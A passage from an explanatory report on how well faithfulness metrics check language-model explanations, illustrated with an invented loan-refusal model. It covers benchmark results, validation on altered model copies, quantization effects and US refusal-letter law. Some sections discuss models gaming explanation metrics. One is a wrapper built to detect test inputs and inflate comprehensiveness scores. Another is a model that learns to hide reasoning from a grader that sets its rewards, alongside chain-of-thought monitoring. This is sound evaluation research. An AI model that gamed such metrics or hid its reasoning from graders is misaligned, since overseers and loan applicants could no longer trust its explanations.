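Under the first rule, the second metric looks much worse than guessing, even though it never ranks a pair wrongly. The later version of the paper therefore gives ties half a point, which makes 0.5 a fair baseline for both kinds of metric.

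Zaman and Srivastava also reach different conclusions in the two versions. In the early one, they reported that all the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline, but in the published one they name filler tokens, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots, as the best metric overall. They changed other parts of the scoring too, so the treatment of ties may not account for the whole difference. Anyone quoting one of these diagnosticity scores should say which version it comes from.

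Yes/no scoring does badly even when ties get half credit. On the fact-check task with Qwen, the yes/no version of the filler tokens test scores 0.500, the same as a metric that ties on every pair. Scoring the test by the change in the answer's probability raises this to 0.828.

### The main results

With graded scores for the four edits, the results were as follows. Each cell gives Qwen first and Gemma second.

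| Metric | Fact check | Object counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
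| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |

The filler tokens metric scored above the 0.5 baseline in all eight measurements, with an average of 0.73, and each difference was statistically significant. No other metric was nearly as consistent. Zaman and Srivastava also report that no other metric significantly beat the baseline on the multi-hop task. That seems wrong for post-hoc CC-SHAP on Gemma, since its score of 0.658 on 200 examples is more than four standard errors above 0.5.

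The simulatability scores near 0.5 are little evidence about the method described earlier in which an observer predicts the model's answers to *other* questions. In this benchmark, a small Llama model predicts the answer that the rationale explains. Both rationales in a pair support that answer, so they will usually help the predictor equally and tie.

### Did the edits work?

A rationale counts as faithful here only if the edit changed what the model relies on. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compare the two rationales by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. If the edit worked, the rationale that matches it should have the lower perplexity. This was true of nearly every pair on the fact-check task, but of fewer than half on the analogy task. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the models had learned the capitals too well for a line in the prompt to override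 them.

This undermines the most impressive numbers in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.898 and 0.939 for Gemma on analogies. The researchers also can't swap the roles of the two texts in the analogy task, because "Paris is a city in France" remains true in both copies and only the rationale about capitals can be false of a model. A metric that for some reason rates sentences about cities higher will score near 1, and one that rates sentences about capitals higher will score near 0. That could be why CC-SHAP scores 0.939 on one model and 0.318 on the other.

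A different problem is that the supplied rationale can contradict the model's answer, as in one of the paper's multi-hop examples. The question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. The planted facts are that he died in 1978 and that the book came out in 2008. The supplied rationale is that the book appeared too late, yet the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.59. The rationale may describe the planted facts correctly, but it can hardly be the model's reason for answering "yes". A more careful test would discard such cases before computing diagnosticity.

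### What the filler-token score responds to

The success of filler tokens needs a closer look. Its score is the probability of the answer $y$ with the rationale in place, minus the probability with dots instead. In one variant, the researchers replace the whole rationale with a single set of three dots. Both rationales in a pair then turn into the same text, and if both lead to the same answer, the second term cancels out of the comparison:

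$$F(u) - F(v) = \big[p(y \mid u) - p(y \mid \text{dots})\big] - \big[p(y \mid v) - p(y \mid \text{dots})\big] = p(y \mid u) - p(y \mid v).$$

The metric therefore ranks rationales by how confident they leave the model of its answer, and the dots don't affect the order. The published scores fit this account. When stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks replaced the dots, Qwen's score stayed at 0.948 on the fact-check task and 0.786 on analogies. The standard version replaces each character separately, so the number of dots depends on the rationale's length and their effect cancels only approximately.

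Greater confidence in this experiment may simply reflect agreement between the rationale and the prompt, which contains the planted fact, although it might still be a sign of faithfulness. If the prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher, a rationale that calls her a lawyer contradicts it, and the contradiction may make the model less sure of its answer. A metric could therefore do well just by comparing the rationale with the prompt. If picking the right rationale were enough to show that a metric measures faithfulness, the perplexity check would be an excellent faithfulness metric on the fact-check task, where it did so almost every time.

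Neither would help the lender, because a language model is likely to score "her employment history is too short" as less surprising than "she lives in postcode A", and as a more convincing ground for refusal, whichever fact it used.

One problem with early answering is that the standard version keeps the first third of the rationale by character count, even if that cuts a word in half. In one example, the prompt contains the planted fact that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. With the full rationale, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.96. With the rationale cut to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability fell to 0.05, even though the planted fact was still in the prompt. The score, which is the drop of 0.91, may be due more to the strange fragment than to any reliance on the stated reason.

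### When the test conditions change

Zaman and Srivastava also varied the experiment on Qwen 7B. The filler-token scores changed a great deal:

| Condition | Fact check | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| One set of dots for the whole rationale | 0.948 | 0.786 | 0.661 | 0.742 |
| Yes/no scoring | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 |
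| Edits to the model's parameters | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | Not tested |
| Rationales that the model wrote | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned version of the model | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to the worry about visible text. It uses MEMIT, a technique that changes stored facts inside the model, so the prompt no longer contains the answer. On the fact-check task, many of these edits failed the perplexity check, so a score near 0.5 is unsurprising. On object counting, the edits passed more often than in the main experiment, yet the filler-token score fell from 0.630 to 0.496. On analogies, the edits were better and the score rose, although a preference for one kind of sentence could also have produced that increase. CC-SHAP fell to 0.130 and 0.246 on the same analogies, so it ranked the unfaithful rationale above the faithful one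 most of the time.

On rationales that the model wrote itself, paraphrasing ranked first instead of filler tokens. Overall, there was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of rationale. The researchers also note that the model's own texts often failed to reflect the edit in the analogy and counting tasks, so the labels there are doubtful. Still, a lender would be scoring texts that its model wrote, and this experiment provides no good evidence that filler tokens works on those.

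The results were not more stable with larger models. The filler tokens score was higher for the 72-billion-parameter version of instruction-tuned Qwen than for the 7-billion version on object counting (0.903 versus 0.663), but lower on analogies (0.218 versus 0.934).

### Tasks whose answers reveal the reasoning

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which the output reveals an intermediate step that the model must have gone through. This let them obtain labels without pairing each rationale with one from an altered copy. As an invented example, suppose a prompt contains one table that assigns each occupation a risk code and another that assigns each code a unique interest rate. If the model answers "7.3%", the rate for code K, it almost certainly used code K. A chain of thought that names code M is therefore unfaithful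 at that step.

The BonaFide benchmark has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Some labels cover the whole chain and others a single step. Most existing metrics performed close to chance, were markedly biased in their verdicts, and did worse on longer chains of thought. The best metric for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, and the best for single steps, a different metric, reached 0.59. Neither was reliable across settings, and both took a lot of compute to run.

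The AUROC is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. It resembles diagnosticity, except that the two texts may answer different questions. The distinction matters in practice, as two refusals show:

| | Score of the true rationale | Score of the false rationale |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second applicant | 0.4 | 0.3 |

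The metric ranks both pairs correctly, so its diagnosticity is 1. But its AUROC is 0.75, because the second applicant's true rationale scores below the first applicant's false one. A pass mark of 0.5 would accept one false rationale and reject one true one. The AUROC is closer to what the lender needs, because the lender has only one letter for each refusal and no false version to compare it with.

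An AUROC of 0.70 is weak for this purpose. At a given pass mark, a test's sensitivity is the share of invalid rationales it flags, and its specificity is the share of valid ones it passes. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a metric with an AUROC of 0.70 that flags 80% of the unfaithful texts (its sensitivity) will also flag about 54% of the faithful ones (a specificity of about 46%). With an AUROC of 0.59 and the same sensitivity, it would flag about 70% of the faithful texts.

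The paper's title slightly overstates these results, since a metric with an AUROC of 0.70 does measure something related to faithfulness. The more serious finding is that the metrics' accuracy doesn't carry over between settings. If a metric is only imprecise, a lender can choose a better pass mark, but if its accuracy depends on the task, the lender can't rely on a figure from someone else's benchmark.

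### Explaining a different system

Another way to obtain known reasons is to have a language model explain a separate system whose rules a program can verify. Model checking software can prove whether a statement holds in every state a system can reach, and can often produce a counterexample if it doesn't. For a fixed lending rule, a model checker could test the claim "this system refuses everyone with 14 months in the job" and return an approved applicant in postcode B as a counterexample. It would serve as an oracle, a source of correct labels, and could cover every combination of facts the rule allows, including ones a human tester would not think of.

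However, these labels concern the language model's account of another system's policy. To give a correct account, the model has to understand that policy, whereas to explain its own refusal faithfully, it would have to report what influenced its answer, with no written policy to consult. A model could be excellent at describing policies and still be poor at explaining its own refusals. Similarly, a proxy might detect false descriptions by comparing them with the policy, but it would have no policy to use for comparison when the model explains itself.

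The first claim is the one that matters when a conventional scoring model makes the lending decision and a language model only writes the letter, an arrangement many lenders could use. The letter should then describe the scoring model correctly, and an exhaustive check against that model's rules is better evidence of this than any faithfulness metric. The rules checked should include some unusual ones, because a language model could describe an ordinary credit policy correctly from general knowledge.

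### Building a test for the loan model

In the invented case, the language model makes the decision itself, so the lender needs altered copies of it. One copy refuses anyone with less than two years in a job, a second refuses anyone in postcode A, and a third refuses only applicants to whom both apply. The third has the same pattern as the lender's actual model. All three refuse the applicant with 14 months and postcode A:

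| File | Employment copy | Postcode copy | Combined copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months, postcode A | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 14 months, postcode B | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 6 years, postcode A | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 6 years, postcode B | Approve | Approve | Approve |

If the lender has access to the model's parameters, it should train each copy on files with the intended decisions and leave the rule out of the prompt. A lender that rents its model may only be able to write the rule into the instructions, and then the proxy may succeed just by matching the rationale to those instructions. Either way, the lender should run all four files, and variations on them, before it scores any text. Unlike a perplexity check, this directly shows which facts change each copy's answer. The lender should drop any copy or case in which the pattern does not hold.

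The next step is to write two rationales that match in length and tone. "We refused the application because 14 months in a job is too short" is true of the employment copy, and "We refused the application because the applicant lives in postcode A" is true of the postcode copy. The lender scores both rationales on both copies. An LLM judge that always finds the employment reason more convincing has a diagnosticity of 1 on the employment copy and 0 on the postcode copy. Its average is 0.5, but it would get a perfect score if the lender tested only the employment copy.

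The combined copy tests for omissions, which are the problem with the loan rationale. The complete rationale names both facts and the incomplete one names only employment. The incomplete version should also mention something irrelevant, such as the applicant's phone number, so that a metric can't score well just by favouring the longer text. A proxy may be good at catching false reasons but poor at catching missing ones, so the lender should report the two results separately.

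These copies also allow a proper test of simulatability. An observer who reads the employment rationale will correctly predict all three of the employment copy's other answers. If she reads the postcode rationale instead, she will predict only one correctly, the approval of the applicant with six years in her job and postcode B. Unlike in the benchmark, the two rationales lead to different predictions, so they receive different scores.

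Some proxies, such as the insertion and hint tests, require the model to write its own text. For these, the lender can collect letters from the combined copy and label each one by whether it gives the postcode as a reason. Suppose 150 letters omit the postcode and 50 include it. If the proxy flags 105 of the letters that omit it and passes 40 of those that include it, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%. Because only 50 letters include the postcode, the specificity has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The lender should choose its pass mark on one set of applicants and measure these rates on another, since a mark tuned and tested on the same letters will look better than it is.

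It also helps to score the letters with a few crude measures, such as their length, their perplexity and the model's confidence after reading them. If one of these does as well as the proxy, the lender has no evidence that the proxy detects anything more.

### From planted to natural reasons

A planted reason is easier to find than most natural ones. It fits in a sentence, the experimenter knows where to look, and in the copies above it completely determines the decision. An applicant's first name, by contrast, might shift the probability of refusal by only a few percentage points, and only for some kinds of application. The lender can test how much the strength of the influence matters by training copies in which the postcode changes the probability of refusal by 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1. If the proxy detects omissions only at 0.8, its sensitivity figure applies only to strong influences.

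How a model acquires a reason may also matter. A copy trained on a clean rule has learned from thousands of decisions that follow it exactly. The lender's real model may have learned an association between addresses and wealth from ordinary text, mixed with many other associations. A more realistic copy would be trained on noisy historical decisions to which the lender had added a postcode effect, without ever stating it as a rule.

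Finally, the lender can test the proxy on influences it did not plant. It runs altered versions of real applications through the unmodified model many times, finds the cases where the postcode changes the decision, and checks whether the proxy flags letters that omit the postcode. These labels are closer to the real problem, but a letter that mentions the postcode may still omit an influence that nobody tested. The lender also has to exclude any proxy that changes the postcode and looks for a mention, because the labels would come from the same experiment.

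The results so far suggest that accuracy will fall when a proxy is moved to a new setting. The filler tokens score dropped from 0.828 to 0.485 on the fact-check task when the model wrote the rationales, even though the planted facts stayed the same. The best metrics on BonaFide did not carry over even from one artificial setting to another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* similarly argues that tests based on hints, truncation and edits to reasoning are each tied to a particular task or shortcut and have to be redesigned for each setting.

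Failure on a planted reason is therefore more informative than success. If the edit worked and the proxy still fails to identify "14 months is too short" as a false explanation for a model that uses only postcodes, the lender has little reason to trust it on subtler cases. If the proxy succeeds, the lender has an estimate of its accuracy for that reason at that strength, and should record the reason and strength next to the score.

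## Checking a proxy after training and model changes

A lender that has tested its proxy on altered copies of its model knows how well the proxy worked on that model and those applications. That result may no longer hold if the lender trains the model to improve its proxy score, if someone updates or compresses the model, or if a new kind of application arrives.

When a proxy's flag rate falls after a model update, the rate alone doesn't show whether the explanations have improved or the proxy has become less accurate. Suppose 20% of refusal letters omit a reason that mattered, and the proxy flags 70% of these letters (its sensitivity) and 20% of the rest (a specificity of 80%). It then flags $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 30\%$ of all letters. After a model update, it flags 25%. Omissions may have halved to 10%, since $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 25\%$. Or they may be as common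 as before and the proxy's sensitivity may have dropped to 45%, since $0.45 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$ is also 25%.

### Training towards the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Suppose the lender rewards its model for the share of influential factors that each letter names. A letter that names a random nine-tenths of the form's fields will score 0.9 on average, and one that names every field will score 1. Adding a field never lowers the reward, so training pushes the model towards "We considered your employment, postcode, credit card, phone number..." The score reaches 1, but the applicant can no longer tell which facts counted against her.

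*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* formalizes this weakness by calling a metric "$\alpha$-gameable" if a model can score $\alpha$ even when its mentions of factors are statistically independent of their effects. The paper proves that the insertion test is 1-gameable, while the CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable. F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable, and 0.5 is its chance level.

These proofs rule out only strategies in which mentions and effects are independent. Suppose the lender's training edits change employment, postcode, credit card and phone number, and only the first two ever affect the decision. A model that cites "employment and postcode" in every letter gets a phi-CCT of 1. The same explanation would be false for an applicant whose bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, but the score would not show this if the training files contained no bankruptcies.

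Deletion tests can be gamed in a different way. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the quoted words, or had those words missing. They wrapped it around an ordinary classifier, which worked as usual on complete texts. When the quoted words were missing, the wrapper set the probability of the original answer to zero. On film reviews, this raised the average comprehensiveness of one method's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy or its explanations of complete reviews. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

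Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper to cheat, so their result shows that such cheating is possible but not that ordinary training produces it. The lender's model could still learn something similar, because a blank employment line makes a file look like a test.

Choosing a prompt by its proxy score is a form of optimisation, even without training. If the lender tries 20 equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the winner will look about 5.6 points better than it is. During training, if a grader that sets rewards can read the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its reward, even if the grader doesn't measure faithfulness. OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, although graders had accidentally seen it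 in some training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses this accidental exposure.

### Training on one metric and scoring on others

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, from May 2026, tests what happens to other metrics when researchers train a model towards one of them. Its method, FaithMATE, has four steps:

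1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. One faithfulness metric scores them.
3. The researchers train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring text or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. They score the trained model on all the metrics and subtract the original model's scores.

The study covers two families of metric. Contextual metrics alter the text, as the four edits to a chain of thought do. The researchers also class CC-SHAP as contextual, although it compares contributions without editing the text. Parametric metrics alter the model, as the erasure method does. The study's erasure score is the share of reasoning sentences whose erasure changes the answer. The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic). They used CC-SHAP only for scoring because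 it was too slow to train on.

| Trained towards | Scored on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Any metric except CC-SHAP | The same metric | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| One of the four edits | Another of the four edits | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One of the four edits | Erasure | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Erasure | The four edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

If training towards one edit did not affect the others, their scores would rise in about half the cases, so 67% is modest transfer. Some pairs conflict. For example, training towards the added-mistake test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing tests whether an answer stays the same after a harmless change, while the other three edits test whether it responds to a harmful one, and that training a model to respond to harmful changes can make its answers less stable under harmless ones.

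They also conclude that erasure is the more reliable target, but this depends on leaving one Llama model out of the 55 cases in the last row. That model was trained by imitation on the logic questions, and its scores on all four edits fell. The other rows include the corresponding Llama models. Including the missing cases gives 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% in the opposite direction. Erasure keeps a small advantage if all the other metrics are counted, since training towards an edit raised them in 74% of cases.

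On the science questions, training directly towards erasure raised the erasure score by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training towards the filler test achieved 83% of that gain, and training towards added mistakes achieved about 21%. The filler test is also much faster to run, taking 0.04 seconds per question compared with 20 minutes for erasure.

Merging trained models produced the most striking scores. The merge combined the parameter changes from a Llama model trained on early answering with those from one trained on filler. On the science questions, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38, and the filler score rose from 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrasing score, for which zero is best, worsened from −0.022 to −0.040. Tracking only the first two scores, which more than doubled, would have missed the decline in the third.

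Higher scores had several causes. In one example, a model was asked which of several faulty wheels would stop a car fastest. Before training, its reasoning pointed to dry brake pads, which were not an option, and it answered "wet brake pads". After training, it gave the same wrong answer, with the reasoning that wet pads grip better because water "acts as a bonding agent". Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning is wrong about brakes, but it supports the answer, and the answer may depend on it. In eight other cases, where only the added-mistake score rose sharply, training had mainly shortened the reasoning, from 899 characters to 730 on average. A single wrong word may matter more in a shorter text.

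The researchers state that they measure only how far the metrics agree under optimisation, not whether the metrics are valid. Scores that rise together could reflect more faithful reasoning or a flaw that the metrics share. Accuracy on the science questions also rose by 6 to 8 points on average, and when a model is surer of its answer, its confidence can drop further after an edit disrupts its reasoning. Separating these explanations would require repeating the training on models whose reasons are known.

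### Compressing or replacing the model

A lender's model may change even if the lender never trains on its proxy. One common change is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs faster and needs less memory. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with their quantized versions, using three quantization techniques and five datasets. Each model wrote chains of thought and counterfactuals.

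Faithfulness scores fell only slightly on average, by 3.9% for chains of thought and 1.5% for counterfactuals. But some combinations of model and technique did much worse, as these results for logical relations between sentences show. The hint score is the percentage of explanations that pass a hint test.

| Model and 4-bit technique | Hint score, before and after | CC-SHAP, before and after |
|---|---|---|
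| Qwen2.5 14B, GPTQ | 90.0 → 41.8 | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AWQ | 90.0 → 93.0 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B, bitsandbytes | 87.0 → 83.4 | 0.74 → 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B, AWQ | 87.0 → 88.6 | 0.74 → 0.47 |

A lender that tracked only CC-SHAP would have thought the first model had improved, and one that tracked only hints would have missed most of the change in the third. A text score would also have missed the first collapse, because an automatic error checker gave the explanations the same average penalty before and after compression. The hint score also fell by about half or more on the other two datasets Wang and colleagues tested this way. They recommend checking explanations separately for each intended use, which seems right because no technique was best throughout.

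An LLM judge may not be an adequate second check. In one study, 48 participants rated explanations from compressed models as less trustworthy and coherent, by up to 8.5%. LLM judges largely agreed with one another about the same explanations, but their ratings did not correlate with the participants' ratings to a statistically significant degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences were subtle and that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

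Replacing a model with a smaller one can have a larger effect. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of its counterfactuals that changed its answer. If this trend holds for the lender's models, moving from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion, about three halvings, would lower that share by more than 35 points. Refusal letters that tell applicants what would have got them the loan would then be wrong far more often, even if the new model made equally good lending decisions.

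### New kinds of cases

A proxy can also give different results on the same model when the cases change. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested this by giving four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, using professional translations. They ranked the languages by resource level, the amount of text available to learn from, estimated from a large web collection. English has about 66 million times as much text in that collection as Yoruba, the lowest-ranked language. About half the questions mainly require knowledge, for example of medicine or world religions, and the rest require mathematics or logic.

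The researchers then applied the four edits to each chain of thought and measured the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer. A larger drop counts as greater faithfulness. The drop after a one-word mistake was 0.16 larger for each tenfold reduction in available text on knowledge questions, but it hardly changed with the amount of text on reasoning questions.

The change came mostly from how often the mistake affected the answer. It noticeably lowered the probability of the answer for 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. When a model gave valid answers to a question in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

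Resck and colleagues propose that models rely on their written reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. A model asked in English which religion a festival belongs to may recall the answer and give it despite a mistake in its written reasoning, but it may have to work the answer out when asked in Yoruba. On this account, a higher score in Yoruba means that the model relies on its written reasoning more often, not that it reports its reasoning more faithfully.

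The trend on knowledge questions has stronger support than the difference between that trend and the one on reasoning questions. Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in resource level, and the models produced a valid chain of thought and answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of English questions. The model that inserted the mistakes also made less precise edits in some languages. When the researchers kept only edits that changed exactly one word, the trend on knowledge questions shrank from 0.16 to 0.10 but remained significant, while the difference between the two trends was no longer significant.

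The lender should therefore not apply a pass mark set on English applications to applications in another language. It can't simply use the model's confidence to correct the mark. Across the eight languages, models relied more on the text in languages where they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97), but within a language, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for others. The effect may be weaker in lending than on the knowledge questions, because the relevant facts are in the application. The lender can check this by testing translated copies of the same files.

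### When to validate again

The lender needs a second measure that nobody uses to train the model, choose prompts or set targets. It should fail in different ways from the first. For example, if the lender trains on mentions, it can hold back a simulatability test, because a letter that lists every field does little to help an observer predict other decisions. The second measure can be slow, since it only has to run on a sample. At 20 minutes each, 100 cases would take about 33 hours on one chip.

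The lender should also hold back some test cases, including factors that the training edits never touched. A set with bankruptcies would expose the model that always writes "employment and postcode", but a random tenth of the training applications would not. If developers keep adjusting the model after seeing its results on the held-back cases, those cases gradually become training data, so the lender needs to replace them from time to time.

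Some changes should trigger a new validation automatically:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Training or prompt selection that uses the score, or any grader that reads the rationale | The second measure and the held-back cases |
| A new model, version, size or compression technique | The full validation, on altered copies of the new model |
| New instructions, letter template or sampling settings | Sensitivity and specificity on newly generated letters |
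| A new language, loan product, form field or group of applicants | Sensitivity and specificity on labelled cases of that kind |
| A new judge or grading prompt | Grading of a fixed set of letters with known labels |

The list is consistent with a concern in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that chains of thought may become less useful for detecting misbehaviour when the training procedure, data or scale changes. OpenAI has run the same tests on several successive models, which makes changes easier to see.

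Each repeat needs enough letters to detect a serious decline. If the lender tests 100 letters known to omit a reason before the change and 100 after it, a 25-point fall in sensitivity, from 70% to 45%, has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the lender could distinguish it from chance. With 25 letters each time, the margin is about 27 points and the same fall could be chance.

A lender that uses a vendor's model may not be told about every update. It can run the same few hundred files each week and compare the decisions and letters with earlier ones. If they differ more than repeated runs of the same model normally do, the lender should treat the model as new and measure the proxy's sensitivity and specificity again before relying on them.

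## Deciding how much a governance decision may rest on the score

A proxy with known error rates can be accurate enough for one decision and not for another. A lender, for example, has to decide what reasons to give a refused applicant, which cases to send to a human auditor, and whether to approve the model for use.

| Decision | What has to be true | Costlier error | Validation that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
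| Giving an applicant reasons | The stated facts are true, the stated reasons influenced the refusal, and no main reason is missing | Sending an invalid letter | Experiments on that applicant's own file |
| Choosing cases for audit | Flagged letters are invalid more often than the rest | Usually a miss, but it depends on the cost of a review | Error rates on labelled letters, and a random sample of unflagged ones |
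| Approving the model | Missing reasons are rare across every kind of application, and the rationales predict the model's other answers | Approving a model that misleads many applicants | Tests on altered copies, and experiments on a random sample of refusals |

### What a flag means

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rationales are invalid, and that the proxy has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

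| | Invalid | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged rationales, 80 (47%) are invalid. This is nearly five times the rate among all rationales, but treating every flag as proof of invalidity would still be wrong more than half the time. The proxy also misses 20 invalid rationales, which make up 2.4% of those it passes.

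These shares change with the number of invalid rationales, even if the proxy works as before. If only 10 of the 1,000 were invalid, the proxy would flag 8 of them and 99 valid ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct.

Combining the two error rates into one number hides information the lender needs. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, which test whether a monitor reading a chain of thought can detect a property of the model's behaviour, multiply sensitivity by specificity. The proxy above would score 0.72, and so would one with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, but the second would flag 270 rationales instead of 170 and miss 10 instead of 20. A vendor's published score also covers only the behaviours the vendor tested, so a model could do well on it and still write misleading refusal letters.

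The lender can also spoil a good proxy in how it responds to flags. Suppose its software has the model rewrite each flagged letter until a version passes. If the model keeps omitting the postcode and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$. The proxy would then let through about 67 of the 100 invalid letters instead of 20. The lender should instead keep the original letter and send the flagged case to someone who can run new experiments on the file.

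### Estimating how many rationales are invalid

The lender sees only that the proxy flagged 17% of its letters. If $f$ is the share flagged, it can estimate the share that is invalid, $\pi$, from the proxy's error rates:

$$\pi = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.17 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.70} = 10\%.$$

If the lender wrongly assumed a sensitivity of 60%, the denominator would be 0.50 and the estimate would be 14%. An error in the specificity can matter more. If the lender used the correct sensitivity but assumed a specificity of 85%, the estimate would be $0.02/0.65 \approx 3\%$. Most letters are valid, so a small change in how often the proxy flags valid letters can add or remove many flags.

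The estimate is also uncertain because both error rates are uncertain. If the lender measured them on 100 letters known to be invalid and 100 known to be valid, the 95% margin of error on the 10% is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Testing 1,000 valid letters instead of 100 would halve the margin to about 4 points. Testing more invalid letters would barely narrow it, although it would give a better estimate of how many invalid letters the proxy misses.

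The proxy's error rates can differ between groups of applicants, so raw flag rates are a poor measure of unequal treatment. Suppose 10% of letters are invalid in each of two languages, and the proxy's sensitivity is 80% in both, but its specificity is 90% in the first and 80% in the second. It will flag 17% of letters in the first language and 26% in the second. An auditor who compared only these figures would wrongly conclude that applicants using the second language receive worse explanations.

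### What the law asks of a refusal letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A plausible reason that played no part in the decision doesn't meet this standard.

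Under the commentary, a lender that refuses credit on the basis of a credit scoring system must also disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what the factor has to do with creditworthiness. So if the postcode was a principal reason, the lender has to tell the applicant. Disclosure would give her something to challenge, though it would not make using the postcode lawful.

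A lender can't solve the problem by listing every reason, because the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help an applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. In the loan case, "length of employment" would be an acceptable description of one reason, so a letter can meet the legal standard for a reason and still be of little practical use.

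For credit scoring systems, the commentary gives example methods of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. An invented scorecard shows how this works:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in present job | 10 | 25 | −15 |
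| Postcode | 5 | 18 | −13 |
| Recent credit cards | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 18 | +2 |

The largest shortfalls are in employment and postcode, so these are the principal reasons. A language model doesn't assign points to factors, so the nearest equivalent is to change one factor at a time and rank the factors by how much each change lowers the probability of refusal. The commentary allows other methods for scoring systems if their results are substantially similar to those of its examples, but it doesn't mention language models. Changing one factor at a time also misses reasons when two or more are each sufficient for refusal.

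The commentary's other category is a judgmental system, where the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". This wording fits a language model badly because the software puts every line of the file into the model's input, so in a loose sense the model has "reviewed" the phone number too. The general requirement to describe the factors actually considered is a better standard, since it doesn't let a lender cite something merely because it was in the file.

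Many lenders will combine a scorecard with a language model. If an applicant passes the scorecard but fails the second stage, the commentary requires the lender to take its reasons from the second stage. If the scorecard puts her in a grey area and the lender refuses her after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages. When a single fact causes an automatic refusal, as the bankruptcy did for the second applicant, the lender must name that fact.

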